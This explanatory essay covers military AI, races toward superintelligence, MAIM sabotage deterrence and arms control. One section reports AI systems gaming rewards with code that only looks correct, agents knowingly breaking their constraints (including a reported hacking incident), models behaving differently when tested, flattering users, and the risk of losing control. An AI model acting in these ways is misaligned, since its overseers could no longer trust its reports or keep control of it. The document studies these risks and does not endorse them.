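# Responses to the military use of AI: technological lead, balance of power and arms control

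## Military AI and the three main responses to it

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that used to need human perception or judgement. They use it to sort intelligence, plan operations, steer drones, find weaknesses in computer networks and predict vehicle breakdowns. States disagree about how to respond to a rival's use of military AI. Some officials and analysts want their country to get so far ahead that nobody can catch up. Others want a balance of power in which no state can dominate the rest. A third group wants potential enemies to agree on limits.

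### What armed forces do with AI

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows the political scientist Michael Horowitz in treating AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a nuclear weapon. Most of its military uses do not involve firing weapons. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a survey from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), lists logistics, training, recruitment and medical support alongside combat. Armies that also guard borders or deliver disaster relief have additional uses for AI.

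A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions for a person to approve or reject. A commander might set an area, a time window and an acceptable level of civilian harm, and the software then compares possible plans within those limits. Similar software helps headquarters command and plan by merging reports from many sensors and comparing courses of action faster than staff could. Persi Paoli and colleagues think such tools could help commanders obey the laws of war, for instance by combining blast radius, population density and timing into one estimate of civilian harm. They also warn that a system trained on the wrong data may mark a man with a gun as a threat in a place where carrying guns is common.

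Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews explained in a November 2026 report. A drone fully controlled by a remote pilot is not an autonomous weapon, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI. With decision support, a person approves the attack beforehand, but this difference is small if that person has only seconds to look.

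In cyber operations, AI helps attackers find flaws and write code to exploit them, and it helps defenders find and repair them. Nuclear forces could also use AI, especially in the networks that carry warnings to leaders and orders to the forces. Several nuclear-armed states have declared that they have no plans to bring AI into nuclear decision-making, though secrecy makes any outside account of these systems partly speculative. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions.

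Weapons research may be the military use of AI that is hardest to observe from outside. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security figures, imagines that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress. The last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines would then begin its first deployment with detection science already fifty years past the level expected by the time it retires. Navies cannot redesign submarines that quickly. Construction of the first Columbia-class boat formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). The tenfold figure is only an illustration, and Pruet and colleagues report that very few measurements exist of how much AI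 speeds up science.

### Particular weapons and a general lead

The term "military AI" covers very different questions, as two events of 2024 show. In December the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN disarmament office (UNODA). The Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of an AI system and encouraged states to address the opportunities and challenges of its military use. In the same year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

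The UN resolution is part of a dispute about particular applications, such as whether an army should field a weapon that picks its own targets, or how much time an officer must have to check an AI's recommendation. The Commission's proposal concerns a rival whose general AI could improve all its forces at once, from codebreaking to factory output. This second dispute is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and superintelligence, a still theoretical AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues observe that scholars of international relations have studied AI's effect on war overwhelmingly through narrow systems, so the older literature is of limited help in understanding general AI.

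A general lead in AI might spread widely because, as Pruet and colleagues note, frontier models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together. If that continues, whoever crosses one threshold first will probably be first across many others. They add that general-purpose inventions have often shifted the balance of power more than any single weapon did. For example, the marine chronometer, a clock built for commercial navigation, let ships determine their longitude, and European navies could soon threaten countries that had been safe from them.

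People who confuse the two disputes propose remedies for the wrong problem. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not restrict a data centre that trains a general model, and a cap on compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI) would do nothing about a cheap drone already at the front. Lonergan similarly distinguishes deterring the *development* of a superintelligent system from deterring particular *uses* of military AI. To deter development, a government would have to tell its rival which threshold not to cross, but nobody can yet describe that threshold or the signs that a rival is near it. A threat against a specific use in a specific situation is easier to state and to believe.

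The disputes overlap in practice. Armed forces can put a large language model inside a command system, and Pruet and colleagues expect more general systems to replace specialised military software.

### Five terms from the study of war

**Deterrence** means preventing an action by making the actor expect to lose more than it gains. In the simplest version, a leader attacks only if the gain *G* is larger than *pC*, where *p* is the probability of retaliation and *C* is the damage it would do. When *C* is the loss of several cities, even a small *p* may be enough to deter an attack. Lonergan, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, adds that a threat works only together with reassurance, because an adversary that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to hold back. North Korea is the standard example of a weak state protected by deterrence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence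 Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon notes that North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

**Second-strike capability** is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who study AI and nuclear deterrence, described how states protect it in different ways. The United States spreads its weapons over land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks. An enemy could try to escape retaliation with a counterforce strike, which aims to destroy nuclear forces before their owner can use them. The strike would have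 to be almost perfect, since a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. The enemy could also try to cut the command network or stop the missiles in flight.

In a **security dilemma**, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. For example, a country might lay AI-assisted sensors on the seabed to guard its coast. A rival that keeps its nuclear missiles at sea may see the sensors as preparation for a first strike and build more submarines, which the first country then sees as a new threat to its coast. AI aggravates the dilemma because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, it is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side has to guess how much the other has.

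A **commitment problem** arises when a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. For example, a government two years away from a system that could paralyse a rival's defences might promise never to use it for conquest. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives two reasons for the rival to doubt this promise even if it is sincere: penalties that deter the government today may look trivial once it has overwhelming power, and its leaders or their aims may have changed by then. The rival may therefore consider a preventive attack, striking now to stop the government from becoming stronger later. Patell and Guest add that the rival needs much less reassurance if it has realistic doubts about whether the advantage is possible or whether the government would abuse it.

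A **decisive strategic advantage** is a superiority so large that its holder can secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and keep doing so. A state that could disarm every nuclear rival for one week would gain a decisive advantage only if it used the week to make its position permanent. Whether a technology is enough also depends on what rivals have. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an EA Forum reference entry, notes that a technology sufficient for world domination in the year 1000 might not suffice today.

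### Lead, balance and limits

Success in pursuing a technological lead would mean reaching transformative AI first, turning it into a decisive strategic advantage and keeping that advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks a lead of only months could be enough if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Pruet and colleagues expect that only the United States and perhaps China could try if the effort needs far more resources than anyone has spent so far. Smaller states could take part as allies or suppliers, and companies would probably build the systems.

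The balance-of-power response would succeed if no state, even the one with the best AI, could dominate the others, and each nuclear power could still retaliate. Large powers can attempt this by keeping pace in AI, protecting their forces and data centres, or threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance. The proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is based on such threats of sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests that the United States make its AI industry more resilient instead of running an all-out race. A smaller state can join an alliance or, like North Korea, acquire its own deterrent, and companies can harden their facilities against attack.

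Arms control would succeed if potential enemies gave up certain weapons, uses or AI projects, and could check on each other well enough for the agreement to hold. Any state can propose such rules, but rules that exclude the leading military powers would restrain little. A conference in Geneva in November 2026 did not settle whether any rules on autonomous weapons will be binding. Companies may play a larger part than they did in earlier arms control. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose a "cartel" of leading states and firms that would enforce standards to keep military AI visibly distinct from civilian AI.

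Each response can apply to particular weapons or to general AI, and it asks for different things in each case.

| | Particular applications | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Field better drones or cyber tools than any rival | Reach superintelligence first and stay ahead |
| Balance | Match the rival's systems, or build defences that cancel them | Keep several powers close together, or protect second-strike forces so that a lead decides less |
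| Limits | Ban some autonomous weapons; keep AI out of launch decisions | Cap compute, or agree not to build superintelligence |

A government can combine these responses. It might race for general AI while negotiating over nuclear command, and a leading power that agrees to preserve rough parity is using limits to maintain a balance of power. Patell and Guest explore another combination, in which the United States might gain the lead but would first convince its adversaries that it would not use that lead to threaten their survival.

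### Why the evidence differs in weight

No state has yet held a decisive AI advantage, so the largest claims in the debate rest on argument, models and analogy, and well-informed people reach opposite conclusions. Fearon holds that AGI is unlikely to undo mutual nuclear vulnerability. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues against this view.

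Fearon objects that much of this literature assumes AGI can do anything the laws of physics permit, so no counter-argument can succeed. He prefers to ask what such a system could not do. For example, it could not foresee the route of a general who tosses a coin in private, and its owner could not rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. Both points seem fair. Fearon's shows how little anyone can establish about superintelligence in advance, but it does not show that the danger is small.

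*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of strategic interactions. Pruet and colleagues sketch a simpler case with two countries. The leader can race ahead or agree to parity, and the country behind can attack the leader's AI programme or wait. Waiting is the better choice for the country behind if AI improves gradually, but attacking becomes more tempting if AI brings a sudden decisive advantage. The choice therefore depends on how AI will improve, which the model does not predict.

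One strength of analogies is that they draw on real events. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, finds that scholars use the nuclear age as a precedent for a technology that forced radical changes in strategic thinking, although AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, is a general-purpose technology. Technical estimates are more reliable where they concern known physics. For example, seawater blocks radar almost completely, and no AI model will change that, though AI may find other ways to search underwater.

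Claims about present weapons are easier to test, because observers can compare them with what happens in wars, including which systems hit their targets, at what cost, and how quickly the enemy adapted. But public information does not always establish how much a human took part in a given attack, as Anews notes. Even a good record on drones provides little evidence about superintelligence, so the best evidence bears on the narrower dispute, which is about present weapons.

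Researchers can already study beliefs about military AI. Karl Mueller, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do, whether or not they are right. A government might strike first because it fears a capability that its rival will never have. The security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed disagreed widely about AI's effects, and none expressed confidence that they could predict the outcome.

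## The argument for a decisive lead

People who want their country to reach the most powerful AI first usually reason in five steps:

1. AI systems will do more and more of the research that improves AI, so progress may feed on itself.
2. A lead of months could then become a large military gap.
3. The leader could use that gap before its rivals caught up.
4. A rival with the same advantage would use it worse.
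5. The country should therefore get there first.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays from June 2024 that has reportedly been influential in Washington. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, opens with the claim that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. According to the forum post *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected superintelligence about a year after AGI, because AGI would greatly speed up AI research. The New Atlantis noted in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* that he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays. This financial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong.

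A lead of months could become a military gap if AI speeds up research. Suppose a country is six months ahead of its rival when its AI starts to make research ten times faster. When the rival reaches the same point six months later, the leader has done what used to be five years of work. Advocates expect the gap to keep widening after that, since better AI would help build still better AI.

Some of this has begun. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. But research also needs chips, electricity and good judgement about which experiments to run, and any of these could become the new bottleneck.

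Aschenbrenner imagines superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his predictions that armed forces without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within years, and that even nuclear deterrents would not save them. He wants America to be first because he thinks a Chinese victory might create a totalitarian world regime that nobody could ever remove.

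Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make the conclusion precise by defining a country as racing if the main aim of its AI policy is to speed up its own development and reach AGI before others. Such a country will avoid rules that slow its own laboratories and will try to slow everybody else's. They point out that the argument also depends on the premise that somebody else is racing or soon will be, which its advocates seldom defend at length.

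### What a lead is for

Advocates of a lead want it for different purposes, and a lead that serves one of them may be useless for another.

The simplest reason to seek a lead is to win. The Trump administration put *Winning the Race* in the title of the AI Action Plan it published in July 2025, and wrote there that victory for the United States and its allies was imperative. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as later proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States leads China and everyone else. His slogan does not define winning, which could mean achieving superintelligence or getting most of the world to buy American chips and software.

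A second group wants superiority as a deterrent. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that going as fast as possible is the only plausible way for the United States to keep "escalation dominance", the ability to prevail at whatever level of violence a conflict reaches. They think only superior strength will stop China's leaders from achieving their political aims, which include control of Taiwan. This requires a lead that lasts as long as China holds those aims, which could be decades, but it does not require world domination.

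Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States use its lead to bargain with China. Once America was clearly going to win, it would offer to stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted safety rules and a ban on spreading the technology. Amodei proposed a similar strategy in "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), but led by a coalition of democracies, or "entente", rather than a single country. He hoped the coalition could turn superior AI into a durable advantage and perhaps an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War.

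The fourth purpose is to allow time for safety work. Only a country that is well ahead can stop to check its systems without losing its lead. Aschenbrenner wrote of "cashing in" part of the lead to do extra work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Amodei returned to the tension between speed and care in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". Semafor, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, summarised his position as being that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei's remedies include controls on chip exports to China, research into safe AI and transparency rules.

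Using a lead for one of these purposes leaves less time for the others. If a country six months ahead spends four months on alignment, it has two left for deterrence or bargaining. A government that wants to bargain must also convince its rival that a deal will protect the rival, which is hard while publicly promising dominance.

American policy does not follow any of the four consistently. Dodge and Hochberg complain that the Action Plan mentions China only twice, and never in connection with Beijing's political goals. They also object to the 2026 National Defense Strategy's claim that a decent peace is possible on terms China could accept. A government that hopes for such a peace is not obviously planning to disarm China. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 processors to China under certain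 conditions. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would be unlikely to let its main rival buy the hardware.

### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the narrative that China is racing for lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have privileged information and something to gain. OpenAI, for instance, has opposed some copyright rules by arguing that they would hurt the United States in the race with China.

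The behaviour of both countries supports the same conclusion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, that talented people still moved between countries and leading laboratories, and that developers were releasing many frontier models for anyone to download. During the nuclear arms race, the superpowers guarded their nuclear scientists and weapon designs far more closely.

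Some evidence points the other way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* counts Alibaba among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence. A company's ambition is different from a state programme, but the Chinese state could take over the company's work or fund it. Aschenbrenner was always worried about that possibility. He expected China to become a formidable competitor if the Communist Party mobilised for the race, whatever it was doing in 2024.

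China's declared policy is cooperative, and its 2025 global action plan called for countries to develop and regulate AI together. Dodge and Hochberg think this is a trick. They argue that China would ignore the rules while the United States obeyed them, and that a general slowdown would help the country that is behind. As evidence, they cite China's record in trade agreements, German cheating on the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet cheating on nuclear treaties. This record is a reason to want strong inspections, but it is little evidence of whether China is trying to build superintelligence. A country that wants everyone to slow down may simply be afraid of losing.

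China's military ambitions are easier to see where they concern particular weapons. Ferguson (2026) writes in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that China dominates drone manufacturing, is developing military swarms and leads in the software that controls them. It lacks data from real combat, largely because it has not fought a war since 1979. China could pursue these capabilities to prepare for a war over Taiwan, without any interest in superintelligence.

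The public evidence suggests that China is not racing at present, though it cannot rule out a secret decision to race or a later change of mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, as well as Rendall and colleagues, fear that American racing would prompt China to start. Chinese leaders have good reason to join a race if they hear that the winner will rule the world.

### Would the lead be large enough to use?

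Aschenbrenner's argument requires a lead that is large and lasts long enough to exploit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the size of the lead by imagining AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Advocates of racing tend to assume that reaching some level lets a country dominate every country below it, including a rival one level behind. Perhaps no such level exists. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but be unable to do much to one at level 29. In that case, a country would have to be far ahead of its rivals to dominate them.

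A wide lead may be hard to get, because each further improvement from more data and computing power tends to cost more than the last, while followers can copy the leader's progress cheaply. They can do so through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one, or through theft. Observers in 2025 generally rated AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where five means withstanding a determined attack by a well-resourced state.

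Aschenbrenner also warned of theft. In 2024, as Axios reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, he said American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security. He proposed treating superintelligence as the country's most important defence project and guarding it accordingly. That might work, particularly if AI helps defenders more than attackers. Until the laboratories are secure, however, American spending on faster development will also help China advance. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects other states to stay close behind for this reason. Their main limit would be the computing power they have to run what they steal.

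Advocates can reply that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly designs better AI, would leave rivals unable to catch up in any of these ways. If each system finds more efficient training methods for the next, progress no longer depends on buying more chips, and a stolen model is out of date within weeks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is possible. The case for a decisive gap depends heavily on whether the gains from each round would shrink, which nobody knows.

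Even a wide lead in AI does not immediately give a country a military lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that a country can quickly turn an advantage in AI into dominance. On this view, military strength still depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Ferguson, who strongly supports American rearmament, says that besides good models a country needs factories that can make drones in huge quantities, training data from real wars, and a political system able to push reform past generals and contractors who benefit from the old equipment. He thinks the United States has world-leading AI but is badly short of drone factories, a shortage that excellent software would not quickly fix.

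Aschenbrenner's robot factories are meant to close this gap too. But somebody has to build the first factories, find the materials and connect the power, and a good design does not speed up physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set. If that takes three years and rivals are six months behind in AI, the rivals will have comparable AI systems long before the leader has the weapons. A cyber weapon would avoid most of the delay because it needs no factory. The argument for a decisive lead is therefore much stronger for sudden attacks on networks than for conquest by drones.

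### What a rival might do while it is losing

A country that is falling behind could attack before its rival's lead becomes decisive. Brundage thinks fear of a rival's AI could start a war, especially if leaders believed the AI would soon cancel out their nuclear deterrent. They might attack on incomplete information because they expected to have only weeks to decide.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure. Most politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them unlikely to fight over it. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking a nuclear exchange over a data centre that appears to be doing nothing harmful. But the United States took that risk in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take it again if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to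 the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China already claims it.

This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's bargain. He wanted to make the offer once American victory was clear, partly to avoid China desperately trying to sabotage the project. But China has the strongest reason to attack at that point. If Washington waits until it is overwhelmingly strong, it may provoke the attack, and if it makes the offer earlier, China can refuse in the reasonable hope of catching up. Rendall and colleagues think he also assumed that the United States could either intimidate China into accepting his terms or disarm it and overthrow its government with tolerable losses.

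A supporter could answer that a rival might attack regardless of what the United States does. American restraint would not protect it from a China determined to get ahead, and a country under attack is better off with superior AI. This is a fair reply if the rival is already committed to racing, but it is much weaker against China as the public evidence describes it.

### The case for speed without a secret lead

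In her chapter of the same collection, Sarah Kreps defends fast development for a different reason. She argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how far a rival has got. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The longer such a period lasts, the more chances there are for a fatal mistake, so a quick and visible passage to AGI might be safer than a slow one.

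Kreps also thinks AGI could help leaders once it arrived. Before imposing a blockade, a president could use a system to simulate how the other side would interpret the move and how the conflict might spread. Rival governments would run their own systems but could agree on common ways to test them. If the systems gave similar forecasts, each side would have a better idea of which moves the other considered dangerous.

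Her argument gives little support to a secret national project. She assumes that governments and competing companies have enough information, such as test results and the size of training runs, to know roughly how advanced everyone is. She admits that a state which reveals its progress to a secretive rival may put itself at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy. The stability she hopes for requires both speed and openness, but competition tends to increase speed at the expense of openness, since a laboratory that fears being copied will publish less.

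Brundage, by contrast, argues that the Cold War became reasonably stable only after both sides had spent years developing the idea of mutual destruction, funding diplomacy and getting their officers to talk to each other. AI could change the balance within weeks or months, leaving no time for any of that. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to one another so quickly that serious fighting starts before anyone in charge understands what has happened. The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

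Kreps and Brundage also disagree about dates, which explains part of their dispute. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, so for her the uncertain period could last a generation. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is roughly right, the uncertain period will be short even without faster development, and governments lack time to prepare.

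### Winning with AI that nobody controls

Even a country that got far ahead, kept its secrets and avoided a war would gain nothing if it could not control its AI. Developers usually train advanced systems by rewarding them for good results, but a system may learn to obtain the reward in a way nobody intended. Brundage notes that current models sometimes write code that looks like a solution but does not solve the problem. He distinguishes between a system that knows what people want, which is getting easier to build, and one that cares about it, which nobody has a comprehensive method for building.

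Rendall and colleagues point to agents that knowingly broke the rules meant to constrain them, citing reports on the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also note that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adjust their behaviour, which makes good test results less reassuring. None of this proves that a superintelligent system would seize power. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

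Racing would probably increase the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum calculate that if it doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long with each generation of AI systems before the next replaces it. They also borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer has built systems up to some level of ability and knows how to handle them safely up to some level, which may be lower. Tests can show that the developer's systems are about to exceed the level it can handle safely. But this warning is useful only if the developer is able to stop, and a developer with a rival close behind may feel that it cannot.

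Commercial competition between AI companies already provides mild examples of the pressure to compromise on safety. Brundage found that outside testers now got between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated in their safety policies that they might relax safeguards if competitors did. A flattering chatbot is far from a catastrophe, but the pressure would be greater if the companies believed that the loser would lose everything.

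*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, urges the "Free World" to win the race and also to avert the existential risks that would remain for any winner. People who favour racing can offer two arguments that it is compatible with safety. One is that alignment research depends on the most advanced models, both as things to study and, later, as researchers, so slowing down AI would also slow down safety. Aschenbrenner makes the other argument, that a comfortable lead gives a responsible country time to be careful.

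The first reply is somewhat convincing for technical research but less so for political work, such as keeping AGI away from people who would misuse it or reaching an agreement that removes the loser's reason for war. Better machine learning will not achieve these goals by itself. OpenAI's own attempt at the plan did not inspire confidence either. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in 2024, after reportedly failing to give it the promised fifth of the company's secured computing power.

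Aschenbrenner's reply depends on the leader stopping. Rendall and colleagues see little concern about alignment in the Trump administration, and add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator inside the United States. The argument is also in tension with itself, because an intelligence explosion is the most plausible source of a decisive lead but also the time when people would find it hardest to understand and control what they were building. A slower process would be easier to control, but rivals could keep up.

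Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the whole disagreement as a table of payoffs for one country, where higher numbers are better. They stress that the order of the numbers matters more than their size.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as advocates see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after the objections | 3 | 1 |

On the advocates' figures, a country should race whatever its rival does. Racing gets it 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival also races. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 2 when they could both have held back and got 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone, because doing so may not bring a decisive advantage, and the payoff for racing together, because of the extra risks. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

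This is correct only in the strict sense of "dominant". On their revised figures, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. A country with any doubt about its rival would still race, unless its own choice affects what the rival does. Suppose the rival is 90 percent likely to race against a racing country and 50 percent likely to race against one that holds back. If the figures are taken literally, racing is then worth 1.2 on average and holding back 1.5. If restraint lowered the rival's probability of racing only to 70 percent, holding back would be worth 0.9 and racing would be the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe that restraint makes a rival substantially less likely to race, and their case depends on it, but Dodge and Hochberg think that China will follow its own interests whatever America does.

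Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention, but set aside, the possibility that losing control of AI would be worse than losing to China. In that case, the 1 in the bottom row would fall below 0, and a country would do better not to race even if its rival had already started. Officials might disagree. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that governments would accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

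## The argument for a balance among peers

A state that cannot get ahead of its rivals in AI, or thinks the attempt too dangerous, can still try to ensure that none of them gains by attacking or threatening it. It can build up its own forces so that an attack would probably fail, or find allies so that an attacker would face several countries. It can also protect enough of its weapons to retaliate after the worst attack it can imagine. Strategists call it deterrence by denial when the attacker expects to fail, and deterrence by punishment when the attacker expects to suffer more than success is worth.

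Deterrence by punishment does not require equal strength. If an enemy can destroy 95 of a country's 100 nuclear missiles, the last five may still be enough to deter an attack. A country could therefore lag in AI and remain safe, as long as nobody else's AI could find or disable those five. Deterrence by denial is more demanding, because the country has to keep up with each new form of attack.

Two American proposals apply these ideas to the race for superintelligence. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would threaten to sabotage any project that might let one state dominate the rest. Under the AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry hard to disrupt and prepare to withstand whatever its rivals build.

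### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, introduced MAIM as one part of a wider plan. The plan was also meant to keep advanced chips and dangerous AI away from terrorists, and to keep the United States competitive. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

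*Superintelligence Strategy* agrees with Aschenbrenner that a country with sole access to superintelligence could dominate every other state, and compares its power to that of the Conquistadors over the Aztecs. The paper argues that rivals could not trust a promise to use this power peacefully, and would be in just as much danger if the country lost control of its AI. They would therefore rather disable the project than wait for the outcome. If every power expects this reaction, none will try for a monopoly.

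In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney restate the argument for two countries. On their account, China would rather risk war than live under American domination, and the United States would rather give up some AI development than fight China, so both accept slower progress. The argument fails if any of its steps is false. In a later essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks it into three claims and gives the first a probability of about 70 percent. If the other two were as likely as the first, and all three were independent, the chance that all are true would be about one in three.

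Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a ladder of responses. States would begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage that degrades a model's training, and then to open cyberattacks. The next step is physical attacks on AI infrastructure, and the last is wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those steps are enough.

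The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which both superpowers had a second-strike capability. Under MAD, a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts before its rival's project is finished. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. They hope that MAIM can hold off a destabilising project for some years, until states have agreed on better means of checking each other, which is a more modest aim than permanent peace.

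Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work, among them an obvious red line (an act that everyone knows will bring a response), clear warning of an attack and near-certain retaliation. They judge that MAIM lacks four of the seven and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja find such comparisons unhelpful, because a plan to act first does not need an arsenal that survives an attack or proof of who attacked. That is a fair answer to part of the list, but MAIM still needs a project that rivals can see and disrupt, a red line that both sides recognise, and some way to keep the conflict small.

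### Seeing the rival's project

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI is hard to hide because it takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories also have weak security, so a capable intelligence service can learn a good deal about their work.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that this will last. Developers may learn to train a model across many scattered sites, or a government may hide a data centre. Even if a foreign government knows where the project is, it may be unable to tell how dangerous the AI has become.

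The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an unlikely critic of MAIM, since its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) nonetheless finds the monitoring problem severe. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software. A model can also improve considerably after training if developers give it better tools or let it work through a task in many steps. Spies would have to judge this from a distance, partly from what foreign engineers believe about their own work. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in the magazine AI Frontiers, likewise argues that Hendrycks and his co-authors underestimate how hard reliable observation is.

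Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular. Without inspections, a state can't tell whether a rival has crossed a line, so it can't credibly threaten to act when that happens, but it can get the inspections only by making that threat. It could instead threaten other AI projects, or targets unrelated to AI, to get the inspections, but its rival would have good reason to resist that as blackmail.

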